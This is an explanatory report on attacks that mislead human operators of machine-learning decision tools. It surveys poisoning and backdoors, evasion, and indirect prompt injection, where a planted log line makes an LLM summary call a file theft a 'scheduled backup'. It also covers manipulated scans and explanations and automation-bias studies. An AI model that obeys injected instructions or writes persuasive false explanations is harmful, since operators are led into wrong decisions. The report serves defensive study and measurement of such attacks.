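# Attacks that mislead or distract human decision makers through machine-learning outputs, and how to measure them

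## Decision-support tools, their attackers and the two kinds of harm

A decision-support tool produces machine-learning output that a person, called the operator, uses to make a decision. Radiologists use such tools to read scans, security teams to pick a few suspicious events out of millions, and public offices to sort cases and applications. A fully automated system acts directly on its output, without an operator.

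An influence attack deliberately manipulates the tool's output to worsen the operator's decisions or make them take more time or effort. The attacker does not have to contact the operator, or even know who that is, because changing something the tool depends on can change what the operator sees. An intruder may want one alert closed, a dishonest claimant may want one claim approved, and another attacker may only want to keep the staff busy elsewhere.

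### From data to decision

The security team at an imaginary company monitors its laptops with a tool that uses a machine-learning model. The team starts with records of past activity (logins, file transfers, programs run), each of which an analyst has marked as harmless or malicious. A training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters until its outputs match the analysts' marks as closely as possible. The trained model then gives every new event a score between 0 and 1, and the tool raises an alert whenever the score passes 0.8, a threshold the team chose.

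One night a laptop sends four gigabytes of files to an unknown server. The model gives this activity a score of 0.93, and the alert goes to the top of the queue. The analyst on duty, who is the operator here, opens the alert, looks up the server, checks the user's recent logins and after ten minutes cuts the laptop off from the network. The decision is correct because an intruder really was copying files, regardless of the score. Likewise, an incorrect decision is a final human decision that is wrong given what actually happened, whatever the model's output was.

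Outputs come in several forms, and a tool may show more than one of them at once:

- a label, such as "malicious"
- a score, such as 0.93
- a ranking, which sets the order in which the operator looks at cases
- an alert, which interrupts the operator
- an explanation, for instance the features of the event that raised the score most
- a written summary or a recommended action
- a referral, which is a case that the tool passes to a person because it is unsure or is set to defer

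What an attacker can do depends on the form of the tool's output. A false label misstates one case. In a ranking, the attacker can push a case down the list, even if its own score is accurate, by raising enough other cases above it. A forced referral takes up someone's time even if it contains no false statement.

### Where an attacker gets in

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the model's life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Three of the attack routes it describes can affect what an operator sees on screen.

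Poisoning corrupts training data so that the model later gives false outputs. A very simple model might be a straight line that separates harmless points from malicious ones. If an attacker adds points that look malicious but are labeled harmless, the next round of training moves the line, and some real intrusions end up on the harmless side. Poisoning can cause errors across many cases or only in specific ones. Targeted poisoning changes the output for a few chosen cases, while backdoor poisoning ties the false output to a trigger, a pattern that the attacker plants in the training samples and later adds to the case the attacker wants the model to misclassify. An attacker who supplies a ready-made model can also tamper with its parameters directly.

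Vassilev and colleagues note that poisoning is hard to carry out in practice because it requires some control over training, but they list real cases. Attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to spoil its spam filter. Somebody also submitted many similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family to VirusTotal, a service that classifies malware, and the service began to misclassify that family. In both cases, the attackers relied on the service continuously updating its models with newly received samples. The imaginary company would have the same weakness if it retrained every week on its laptops' recent activity.

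Evasion changes an input at the time of use without changing the model. In the textbook version, from image recognition, the attacker starts with an input x and searches within a small distance ε of it for another input x′ whose output f(x′) is the one the attacker wants. An intruder on a laptop can change the input by splitting the four gigabytes into small transfers during office hours. If this lowers the score from 0.93 to 0.3, no alert appears and the analyst has nothing to judge. If the score falls only to 0.81, the alert still appears, but near the bottom of the queue.

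The newest of the three routes, indirect prompt injection, is possible because many tools now use a language model to write the summary the operator reads. The model receives its instructions and its source material as text through the same channel, so a third party who controls some of the material can put instructions into it. The intruder might fill a field in the laptop's log with a sentence telling the model to describe the transfer as a scheduled backup. According to Vassilev and colleagues, researchers have used this route to make systems produce arbitrarily incorrect summaries and to suppress particular sources. The instructions can sit in a part of a document that no reader sees, or be encoded and accompanied by a request to decode them. They can also tell the model to carry out a long task before it answers, so that an accurate summary arrives late.

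How well these attacks work depends on what the attacker knows about the system. In NIST's terms, a white-box attacker has full knowledge of it, a black-box attacker has little or none and may only be able to submit inputs and see outputs, and a gray-box attacker is anywhere in between. Two kinds of attack that look like theft or snooping can give an attacker more of this knowledge.

In a model extraction attack, the intruder submits many inputs to the model, records the outputs and fits a private copy to the pairs. The intruder can then test thousands of variants of the file transfer on the copy offline and use only the one that scores lowest, so the security team never sees the failed attempts. Vassilev and colleagues describe extraction as often a step towards other attacks, though they also report that an exact copy is impossible and that even a functionally equivalent one is computationally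 prohibitive to obtain. But the intruder only needs a copy that makes some of the same mistakes as the original.

The other is membership inference, by which an attacker works out whether a given record was in the training data. Training minimises the model's loss (its measure of error) on the training records, so a common method is to guess that a record was among them if its loss is below a threshold. For a patient in a study of a rare disease, this disclosure is itself a harm. An attacker planning an influence attack benefits less directly, by using membership inference for reconnaissance. For example, an intruder who finds that the model never saw a certain family of malware has some reason to expect the model to detect it poorly. Membership inference can also be used to help extract the training data itself, which would help the attacker build a better copy of the model.

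### A plan to measure the effect on people

None of these routes includes a measure of the human outcome. At a workshop whose proceedings the US National Academies published in 2019, one speaker said that useful metrics for a system's end-to-end robustness were lacking. He added that simple algorithms sometimes serve users' needs best, for example in decision support for cyber analysts.

Daniel Clouse, a research mathematician for the US Department of Defense since 2002, proposed such metrics on a research poster. The poster is undated, but it cites *BadNets*, an August 2017 paper by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg on backdoors in the machine-learning supply chain, so it dates from that month or later.

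Clouse planned a simulation language, metrics and mitigations. A designer would use the language to draw a tool as a set of datasets and models, together with the people who use it, and to mark the points open to attack. Clouse's example is a news recommendation service. The attacker would also have a drawing, an approximate one based on what an outsider can observe of the real system. This matters most for tools that combine several models, since an attacker can combine the weaknesses of each to affect the whole tool. The mitigations were to include sharing indicators that identify malicious actors, and design guidelines based on game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others do.

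Clouse's "influence metrics" were meant to measure the impact on human decision makers who use the models' results, with and without adversarial influence. In this report, that means giving operators the same decision task in a clean condition, with the tool's unmanipulated output, and in an attacked condition, with its manipulated output. The two kinds of harm he named are incorrect decisions, for example after evasion, and distraction, where decision makers spend unnecessary resources to reach a correct decision.

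It seems that the simulation language was never released and the metrics were never used to measure anything. CPS-VO's online archive list, *Posters*, has only an abstract and a short biography for the poster. In a similar but much later project, *A Framework for Adversarial Analysis of Decision Support Systems Prior to Deployment*, Bissey, Gatesman and colleagues (2025) simulate attacks on decision-support systems that learn by trial and reward. They make precisely timed changes to what the system observes and assess the outcome in a strategic scenario. But they analyse the behaviour of the trained agent, whereas Clouse wanted to measure people.

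### Four outcomes of one attack

The poster's definitions mix whether the decision was right with whether it took more effort than it should have. Separating the two gives four possible outcomes. Effort counts as raised here when the operator spends more time or other resources than the same task takes in the clean condition (ten minutes for the laptop alert).

Suppose the intruder uses the planted log line, and the summary on the analyst's screen reads "scheduled backup". The outcome then depends on the analyst.

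| | Effort normal | Effort raised |
|---|---|---|
| Decision correct | The analyst knows that backups run only at weekends, ignores the summary and isolates the laptop after ten minutes. No harm. | The analyst has doubts, phones the backup team, compares logs and isolates the laptop after ninety minutes. A distraction. |
| Decision incorrect | The analyst accepts the summary and closes the alert after ten minutes. An incorrect decision. | The analyst checks for ninety minutes, finds a backup job that seems to match and closes the alert. Wrong and costly; the poster has no name for it. |

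The attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs on which the model gives the output the attacker wants, is 100% in all four cells of the table. This measure is the usual one in research on adversarial machine learning, but here it is the same for a harmless attack as for the worst one.

The two categories leave a gap for decisions that are both wrong and time-consuming. Clouse defined a distraction as ending in a correct decision, so this case is not one. It does count as an incorrect decision, but that category ignores the ninety minutes spent, so a tally would treat it the same as the alert that the analyst closed after ten. The extra time most likely came from other alerts.

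An attack can also reduce the operator's effort. An analyst who believes the summary may wrongly close the alert in three minutes, faster than without the attack. In the table, this counts as normal effort, which means only that effort did not rise. A delay can also spoil a formally correct decision, because the files may be gone after ninety minutes. For urgent tasks, whether the harm counts as a distraction or an incorrect decision therefore depends on the deadline chosen.

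A single case also cannot show that the attack caused the outcome, since the analyst might have closed the alert anyway. Showing causation requires comparing many decisions in the clean and attacked conditions, and later sections give the formulas.

### Integrity and availability

Incorrect decisions and distractions seem to correspond to two established security terms, integrity violations and availability breakdowns. In the NIST taxonomy, an integrity violation forces a system to perform against its intended objectives and produce the predictions that the adversary wants. An availability breakdown disrupts other users' timely and reliable access to the system. Distraction could be seen as a loss of availability because the attack makes the operator's attention unavailable.

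This works as a first approximation, but it breaks down because integrity and availability both describe the state of the machine. Sixty false alerts in one night are an integrity violation, since the outputs are wrong while the tool keeps running and responding promptly. Yet if the analyst sorts them all out correctly, the only harm is distraction. Conversely, an attacker who knocks a tool offline causes an availability breakdown, but an analyst who has to decide without the tool may well decide wrongly. Some poisoning is even harder to classify this way. Vassilev and colleagues class poisoning that degrades a model's overall accuracy under availability, but the model's operator would still get an answer every time, and more of the answers would be wrong.

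An integrity violation can also have no effect on the decision, as with the analyst who knew the backup schedule. *Position* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2025) is a paper on human factors in attacks on AI-assisted decisions. One of its main points is that an attack that fools the model is only halfway successful, because the false prediction still has to affect the final decision. The NIST taxonomy does consider the user at one point, where it warns that integrity violations in generative systems let attackers exploit people's trust in those systems. But it doesn't classify attacks by what the person then decides.

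### How much research there is

Most research on adversarial examples studies the model rather than the people who use its outputs. Fan and colleagues examined the 9,275 entries for 2021 to 2025 in a list of papers on adversarial examples maintained by the security researcher Nicholas Carlini. They judged that 9 of them, about 0.1%, dealt meaningfully with human factors. Four of the nine concern trust in AI systems, three concern ethical and social implications, and two concern human perception. Fan and colleagues found none in the categories for impact on decision-making, usability, or humans in the loop.

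Fan and colleagues first kept the papers whose title or abstract contained at least one of a set of human-centred keywords. They then used a language-embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers, to measure how similar each abstract was to short descriptions of six topics, with a threshold of 0.4. Finally, they checked the results by hand.

The keyword step was a weak filter, letting through 5,719 papers, or 62% of the list. Its keywords include "confidence", "behavior" and "perception", which are common even in papers about models alone. (Fan and colleagues mention 15 keywords but print 14.) Selection therefore depended almost entirely on the similarity threshold, and an abstract with five sentences on an algorithm and one on a user study could easily fall below 0.4. Fan and colleagues do not report how many relevant papers the filter missed.

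The list gathers papers from a single preprint server, so it omits work that appeared only in medical journals or at conferences on human-computer interaction. The bibliography of the same paper includes a 2021 study by Zhou and colleagues of how human readers and an AI diagnosis model cope with adversarial medical images, and a 2023 paper by Lu and colleagues on attacks meant to reduce people's reliance on AI advice. Both are about human decisions under attack, yet the decision-making column shows zero for those years. Either the two papers were not on the list, or the filter dropped them or put them under another heading. The true number is surely higher than nine, but the field would still look small unless that number were many times higher.

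## How a false output becomes a wrong decision

An operator who sees a false output can make a wrong decision either by accepting it or by rejecting it and then misreading the evidence without the tool's help. For example, an analyst might believe a false summary that describes a laptop's activity as a "scheduled backup", or might reject the summary and then misread the laptop's logs. The intruder gains the same from either mistake, so an estimate of the damage has to include both.

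### The acceptance formula

Let a be the chance that an operator accepts a false output, and h the chance that the operator decides wrongly without the tool's help. Operators who accept the false output are wrong every time. The rest, a share of 1 − a, are wrong with probability h. For one attacked case this gives:

P(error) = a + (1 − a)h

A hypothetical benefits office decides 1,000 claims using a tool whose output is always right unless it is manipulated. Staff accept true outputs 90% of the time. When they reject an output and decide alone, they err 10% of the time. In the clean condition, the probability that they reject a true output and then err is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, so the office can expect 10 wrong decisions.

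Now an attacker falsifies the output for 50 of the claims, and the staff accept false outputs 60% of the time. The chance of error on each of these claims is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.64, which makes 32 expected errors. The other 950 claims still produce 9.5, so the expected total rises from 10 to 41.5. The attack success rate on the 50 claims is 100%, but the staff still decide 18 correctly on average.

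Here, the staff's acceptance of false outputs affects the total number of errors more than their own skill does. If they accepted only 30% of false outputs, the total would fall to 28, whereas halving their own error rate to 5% would reduce it only to about 36. But they would have to become more suspicious of false outputs without rejecting more true ones. If they also halved their acceptance of true outputs, to 45%, they would make about 71 errors, many more than the attack causes when they are trusting.

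Fan and colleagues use an all-or-nothing version of this rule in their simulations. The operator follows the tool whenever a reliance score reaches a threshold and otherwise decides alone, so a corresponds to the share of attacked cases in which the score reaches that threshold. They also assume that an attack cannot deceive the person directly, so h is the same with and without the attack.

When people reject a false output, their error rate may be lower or higher than their average. It may be lower because people probably reject an output most often when they already know the right answer. But a false output can also influence someone who doesn't accept it. A claims officer who distrusts a high fraud score may still search the file harder for signs of fraud, and find something that looks suspicious.

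h′ is the error rate among operators who reject the false output. If h′ is 30% instead of 10%, the chance of error on an attacked claim rises to 0.72 and the office's total rises to 45.5 errors. At 50%, the total is 49.5. Each increase of ten percentage points in h′ adds two errors, up to a maximum of 59.5, when operators get all 50 attacked claims wrong.

### Planted errors

Researchers can estimate the effect of a false output by writing one themselves and showing it to people who don't know it is false. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

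| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly, right suggestion | Rated correctly, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

This is close to a comparison of the clean and attacked conditions, since the radiologists had a suggestion in both columns. The difference between the columns therefore includes both the help they lost and the harm they suffered. A comparison with unaided reading would measure only the harm.

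The drop is large, but it may not carry over to a working clinic. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the radiologists thought the suggestions came from a newly developed product, but no such product existed. Also, nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong, far more than a hospital would probably tolerate from a real tool. It isn't obvious which way this error rate biases the result. Frequent errors give people more chances to become suspicious, so rare ones might fool them more often.

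The harm was smaller in a larger study with a different task. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states on written cases of acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused each patient's condition. Their accuracy was 73.0% without a model. A standard model's predictions raised it by 2.9 percentage points and a systematically biased model's predictions lowered it by 11.3, a gap of about 14 points between the two conditions. Adding explanations to the biased predictions made no significant difference. The clinicians also had each patient's symptoms, physical examination and laboratory results, which may be why they were misled less than the radiologists.

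The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes biased models that relied on irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. These models resemble ones with a backdoor, except that no attacker chose the trigger.

More recent trials use language models, which give their advice in fluent prose. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomized trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases. Half could consult unaltered recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The other half could consult recommendations that the researchers had deliberately made wrong in three of the six cases. Blinded reviewers scored the physicians' reasoning at 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second, an adjusted difference of 14.0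 points. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

These averages understate the effect of a single false recommendation, because the second group received correct advice on half its cases. If both groups did equally well on those, the adjusted difference on the other three cases was about 28 points. Consulting ChatGPT was also voluntary, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants did so. Operators can't accept a recommendation they never open, so in practice *a* is the chance that the operator looks at the output multiplied by the chance that someone who looks will follow it.

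All the physicians had taken a 20-hour course in AI that included how to evaluate a model's output critically. The course evidently didn't make them immune to false outputs, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it can't show whether the course helped.

Planting an error in a model's output simulates an attack that has already fooled the model. This gives a reasonable estimate of how people would respond to the false output if the real attack changes nothing else on the screen. It can't show how often an attacker would succeed in fooling the model. Researchers also choose their errors to suit an experiment, while an attacker could try many versions and use the most believable one.

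### Natural errors

Other studies use mistakes that a model really made. In *Misplaced Trust*, Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020) asked 175 adults online which of two similar animals a photograph showed, or which of two photographs had more people in it. The recommendations came from real image models, but the researchers chose the questions so that half the recommendations were wrong.

On the animal questions with a wrong recommendation, participants who saw the recommendation were right 21.9% of the time, compared with 58.0% for those who didn't. On the crowd questions, the figures were 35.4% and 71.4%. Rearranging the formula gives a = (P(error) − h) / (1 − h), which is 62% for animals and 50% for crowds if people who set the recommendation aside err as often as people who never saw one. The same method gives 77% and 65% for correct recommendations. So participants did distinguish correct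 recommendations from wrong ones, but followed the correct ones only about 15 percentage points more often.

It is important to trace a wrong decision back to its cause, because an operator who agrees with a false output may have reached the same wrong answer alone. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomized trial in which pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with a model's help. The model was wrong in 120 of them, and the pathologist's final diagnosis matched the wrong prediction in 93 of those (77.5%). But in 81 of the 93, the same pathologist had also been wrong without the model. The pathologist had changed from a correct diagnosis to the model's incorrect one in only 12.

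Some researchers count every decision that matches a model's wrong suggestion as automation bias. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation study with residents in breast imaging, used this rule. Applying it to the pathologists would give 93 cases of automation bias, nearly eight times the number in which the model demonstrably changed a correct diagnosis.

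There were only 12 harmful changes in 5,264 diagnoses because the model was seldom wrong, and wrong mostly on cases that people also found hard. But at most 39 of the 120 diagnoses could have been right without the model, so the pathologists gave up a correct answer in at least 31% of the cases where they had one. An attacker can change both how often the model is wrong and which cases it gets wrong. A fraudster, for example, wants one particular claim approved, even if an unaided reader would easily spot the fraud. People get more of the easy cases right on their own, so an attack can spoil more correct decisions, although operators may also be quicker to notice that the output is wrong.

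Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) got a similar figure for language-model advice in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer each question unaided, then let them revise the answer after seeing the model's answer and its sources. Accuracy over 736 decisions rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 48 decisions the physician was right at first and the model was wrong, and the physicians abandoned their correct answer in 17 of these (35%). Fifteen of those 17 were among the 23 decisions in which the physician thought a cited source supported the wrong answer. Committing to an answer first probably made the physicians harder to sway, whereas in ordinary use operators often see the output before forming a view.

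### Why operators accept false outputs

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation. In a 2010 review summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), Parasuraman and Manzey attributed the bias to how people divide their limited attention, giving less to what the machine seems to have covered.

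Eye tracking offers some support for this. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that a team led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham had ten readers interpret mammograms unaided and then, six weeks later, with a commercial tool. For cancers the tool missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% to 39%. Their eyes also settled on the images slightly less often (0.44 times a second instead of 0.47) and for slightly less time (0.54 seconds instead of 0.56). These differences are in the expected direction but look too small to explain the 32-point drop on their own. The readers may have looked at the right spot and then decided it was harmless because the tool hadn't marked it.

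The tool's false alarms had the opposite effect. Among healthy patients whom it wrongly flagged, the share that readers correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%. Low suspicion scores may have reassured readers, since the tool marks any region that scores at least 10 out of 100, and even a low-scoring mark counts as a false positive. In one healthy case that the team illustrated, the marks scored between 10 and 35, and the number of readers who wrongly called for a recall fell from six to two. The finding on missed cancers is more useful to an attacker who wants a cancer or an intrusion missed.

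False positives can mislead people with little experience. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without the AI tool, but only 7 of 30 when it showed a false finding. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced ones. In Dratsch's study, inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggested rating that was too high. But seniority is a weak safeguard, because even the very experienced radiologists in that study misrated more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion.

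Time pressure can also lead people to accept a false output. In the research that Fan and colleagues reviewed, people with tight deadlines tended to follow the tool, while those with more time could check its suggestions and made more accurate decisions. But people can follow false outputs even without a tight deadline, as physicians did in the trial in Pakistan, where they had 75 minutes for six cases. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that users defer more when an output is harder to verify independently. An attacker might therefore have more success by targeting the cases that take longest to check.

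The effect of high stakes on reliance is less clear. Fan and colleagues cite studies in which people became more willing to use AI when errors were costly, but their own equations, based on a different study, make reliance fall as risk rises. Both effects could occur in different settings. A simulation that includes only one of them is not enough to establish how an emergency department would respond to an attack.

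Showing how confident a model is may not stop people from following its wrong outputs. Dratsch suggested displaying the probability of each output, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*. Suresh and colleagues had already tried something similar, with short videos that gave the model's probabilities for the case at hand. For some of the wrong animal recommendations, these probabilities were very low and almost equal, a clear sign that the model was unsure. Participants still followed 72% of those recommendations, compared with 85% of the wrong ones that looked normal. Participants who scored well on a test of mathematics and machine learning tended to disagree more after watching the video, and those who scored poorly tended to agree more, though most of these differences weren't statistically significant.

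A rating from outside the model seems more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomized trial in which 72 physicians with AI training worked on six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a traffic light. The researchers derived the rating and traffic light from the average of three language models from different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

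The source of a confidence rating matters in an influence attack because the model's own confidence is part of the output that the attacker manipulates. An evasion attack can search for an input that the model gets wrong with high confidence. Three separate models are harder to fool at once, but if they all read the same log or patient record, an instruction hidden in that text could reach all of them.

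### Manipulated scans

In the studies described so far, the operator saw genuine evidence and only the advice was false. Some attacks also change the evidence. *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (Zhou et al., 2021) tested this with mammograms. The study used a generative adversarial network, in which one model learns to make images that a second model can't tell from real ones, to alter the parts of a mammogram that matter for diagnosis. The altered images made a diagnosis model give a wrong answer in 69.1% of the cases it had previously got right.

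The acceptance formula can include that attack success rate. If the attacker fooled the benefits office's tool on only 69.1% of the 50 claims, the staff would make about 22 errors on those claims instead of 32. This assumes that a failed attempt leaves the tool's output true and the staff's behaviour unchanged.

Five breast-imaging radiologists also tried to pick out the altered mammograms by eye and identified between 29% and 71% of them. Spotting a fake is a different task from making a diagnosis, so these figures don't give a value for a or h. They probably overstate how often a radiologist would notice an altered image in daily work, when they aren't looking for fakes.

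In *CT-GAN* (2019), Mirsky and colleagues trained a pair of neural networks to add lung cancer to three-dimensional CT scans or remove it, then hired three radiologists to diagnose 70 tampered and 30 authentic scans. The radiologists diagnosed malignant cancer in 99% of the patients whose scans had cancer added, and judged 94% of the patients whose scans had cancer removed to be healthy. A leading lung cancer screening model misdiagnosed every patient whose scan had been tampered with. Three radiologists are a small sample, but the effect is large enough to leave little doubt that the tampering misled them.

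For removed cancers, this puts the operator's own error rate at 94%. If operators accept the tool's false output 60% of the time, as in the invented example, they will be wrong about 98% of the time (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.94), compared with 94% if they ignore the tool. Careful reading and scepticism barely help against this attack because the attacker has also changed the scan that the operator checks the output against. The radiologist would need other evidence, such as an earlier scan or a biopsy.

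Experiments with planted and natural errors are a good guide to attacks that leave the original evidence intact, such as a poisoned model that reads an authentic scan, or a hidden instruction that falsifies a summary while the original logs remain available. They underestimate how often a tampered scan would lead to a wrong decision, because their participants could still find the right answer by looking at the original evidence.

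## How explanations make wrong advice persuasive

Many tools show an explanation beside each recommendation to help the operator judge whether to follow it. An attacker who controls only the explanation can't cause the model to make errors, but can exploit the ones it already makes. A more convincing explanation raises the chance that the operator accepts a false output, which is a in the acceptance formula. The attacker can also weaken the explanation of a correct recommendation so that the operator rejects it.

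An explanation can mislead by misdescribing the model or by making a good case for a wrong answer. Suppose a backdoor trigger causes the security team's tool to wrongly label the laptop's file transfer harmless. If the explanation lists the time of day and the user's job as the main reasons, it misdescribes the model and gives the analyst no reason to look for a trigger. A language model might instead write that large transfers are routine in this department and add a statistic about backups, which supports the wrong label without describing how the model reached it. Someone would have to compare the first explanation with the model to expose the error, and the analyst would have to check the second against the logs.

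### Explanations that hide what a model uses

*How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) gave an early formal account of explanations that misdescribe a model. In its set-up, a user who can't see inside a model B decides whether to trust it from an explanation E, a short set of if-then rules that imitates B. The explanation's fidelity is 1 − L(E, B), where L(E, B) is the average disagreement between the rules and the model. An explanation is misleading if it leads the user to trust an untrustworthy model or distrust a trustworthy one.

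They proved that even an explanation with perfect fidelity can mislead, assuming that users judge a model by the features its explanation mentions. This is possible because features overlap. If a bail model uses race, and other details about the defendants together reveal race, rules built from those details can reproduce every output without mentioning race. Comparing the rules' outputs with the model's would not reveal the omission.

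Perfect overlap isn't necessary. Lakkaraju and Bastani showed that a misleading explanation of an untrustworthy model exists whenever

L(E, B) + 2ε_R + ε_A ≤ ε_+

Here E is the best explanation with no restrictions, and ε_R is the disagreement between B and the best substitute model that avoids the objectionable features. ε_A is the fidelity lost when the explanation of that substitute must also look acceptable, and ε_+ is the most disagreement users will tolerate. With invented values of 2%, 3% and 1% for the terms on the left, the left side comes to 9%, so users who tolerate 10% can be deceived.

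To test this on people, Lakkaraju and Bastani built a bail model that used race and gender. They then wrote an algorithm to find rules that closely match the model's predictions but leave out the features users object to and favour those they expect, such as earlier jail terms. Experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times more likely to trust the model when they saw these misleading rules than when they saw its real ones. The experiment measured trust in the model as a whole, which an institution might assess before anyone uses it. It doesn't show how often a judge would follow a wrong recommendation about one defendant.

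### Explanations fitted to the reader

In 2024, Li and Yin, in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, tested whether an attacker could learn how people respond to explanations and then steer individual decisions. Their participants had four kinds of task:

- decide from a short profile whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year
- decide whether a defendant would reoffend within two years
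- decide whether a text was biased
- decide whether a text was toxic

Each case came with a recommendation from a model that was right between 62% and 86% of the time, depending on the task. The explanation gave each feature or word a score showing how much it counted for or against the recommendation. The genuine scores came from LIME and SHAP, two standard methods for estimating them.

Li and Yin first collected decisions from 272 people, who worked on 15 cases each. They used this data to train a small neural network to predict a person's decision from the case, the recommendation and the explanation, and it was right 65% to 79% of the time. For each new case, they chose the decision they wanted and adjusted the explanation's scores from random starting values to make the network predict it. The scores had to add up in favour of the recommendation, which never changed. The method needed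 no access to the model that made the recommendation, so the explanations carried almost no information about how that model worked.

Li and Yin played the role of attackers who tried to make decisions unfair. For example, they steered participants towards predicting that Black defendants would reoffend and white defendants would not. They showed manipulated explanations to 310 people and genuine ones to another 603. They then compared error rates between groups, such as the share of Black and of white defendants whom participants wrongly expected to reoffend.

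The manipulated explanations made false positive rates significantly less fair in the income and reoffending tasks, and false negative rates significantly less fair in the biased-text task. In the toxic-text task, the effect on false positives was only marginally significant (p < 0.1). Every experimental group saw the same recommendation for a given case, so these differences come from the explanations. They are differences in decisions rather than opinions, but they don't show how many more decisions were wrong, because a gap between two groups can widen when errors rise in one or fall in the other.

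Participants mostly didn't notice anything odd, and rated the manipulated explanations about as transparent, useful and easy to understand as the genuine ones. The exception was the toxic-text task, where participants shown manipulated explanations trusted the model significantly less than those shown LIME explanations. People did this task well, getting more than 80% of decisions right when the explanations were genuine, so they may have been better able to see that the manipulated scores made no sense.

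An automatic check might not do much better. The correlation between the total score and the model's prediction ranged from 0.38 to 0.73 across the tasks for the manipulated explanations and from 0.40 to 0.78 for LIME, so the two would be hard to tell apart by this measure. The manipulated explanations would be easier to detect in a tool that normally used SHAP, where the correlations were 0.88 to 0.97.

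The same method also helped people. Li and Yin replaced the attacker's target with a decision that combined people's independent judgment with the model's recommendation, which was generally more accurate than either alone. In every task except toxic text, where there was little room to improve, the 276 participants who saw explanations steered towards this target made significantly more accurate decisions than people who saw genuine explanations. They didn't notice the manipulation either, so an operator can't rely on an explanation's appearance to tell whether it is being used to help or to harm.

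### Well-argued wrong answers

A language model can write an argument for its answer, which gives an attacker more room to persuade than feature scores do. *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) defines an adversarial explanation attack as one that manipulates how such an explanation is presented to win trust for an incorrect answer. Fan, Zhang and Yuan also wrote the *Position* paper on human factors.

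Their attacker can't change the question, the recommended answer or the options on screen. What the attacker can do is alter the template that sets the explanation style in a clinical tool, corrupt the model's fine-tuning data, or intercept the text on its way to the screen and rewrite it. The result must still read properly and fit the context. Fan and colleagues vary it along four dimensions:

- reasoning: a what-if scenario, a list of deciding features, an analogy, a step-by-step derivation, a statement of uncertainty, or a shift in how the reader looks at the question
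- evidence: citations and statistics, or equations and proofs
- style: flattering or sympathetic
- format: visual emphasis, such as bold type, bullet points and emoji

Each dimension also has a plain version, which makes 126 possible combinations.

The experiment had 205 participants, recruited at a US university and on a crowdwork site. Each saw 40 questions from MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice, exam-style questions. Each question came with an answer attributed to an AI and a short explanation written by Llama 3.3 70B. Ten answers were right and 30 were wrong. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and gave their main reason for the rating.

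Fan and colleagues measure the effect with a trust miscalibration gap:

ΔT(q, s) = E[T(u, q, e_A(q, s))] − E[T(u, q, e_B(q))]

T is the rating that user u gives on question q, and E is the average over users. The explanation e_A supports a wrong answer using framing s, and e_B supports the right answer. A positive gap means people trusted the wrong answer more. Averaging the gap over all questions gives a score for each framing.

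Among the ratings that participants said they had based on the explanation, about 65% of the total, average trust in right and wrong answers was almost the same, at 4.59 and 4.53. Across all ratings, trust was 0.37 points higher in right answers than in wrong ones.

Fan and colleagues write that adversarial explanations preserved "the vast majority of benign trust". One way to measure this is a trust-retention ratio, average trust in wrong answers divided by average trust in right ones. The ratio is 99% for the explanation-based ratings and about 92% for all ratings. It exaggerates the attack's success because the trust scale starts at 1. If participants had given every wrong answer a 1 and right answers the actual average of about 4.8, the ratio would still be 21%.

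The overall averages hide large differences between questions:

| Questions | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3.69 | 4.98 | −1.29 |
| Medium | 4.79 | 4.88 | −0.09 |
| Hard | 4.73 | 4.53 | +0.20 |
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 | +0.51 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 | +0.34 |
| Physical sciences and engineering | 4.68 | 4.76 | −0.08 |
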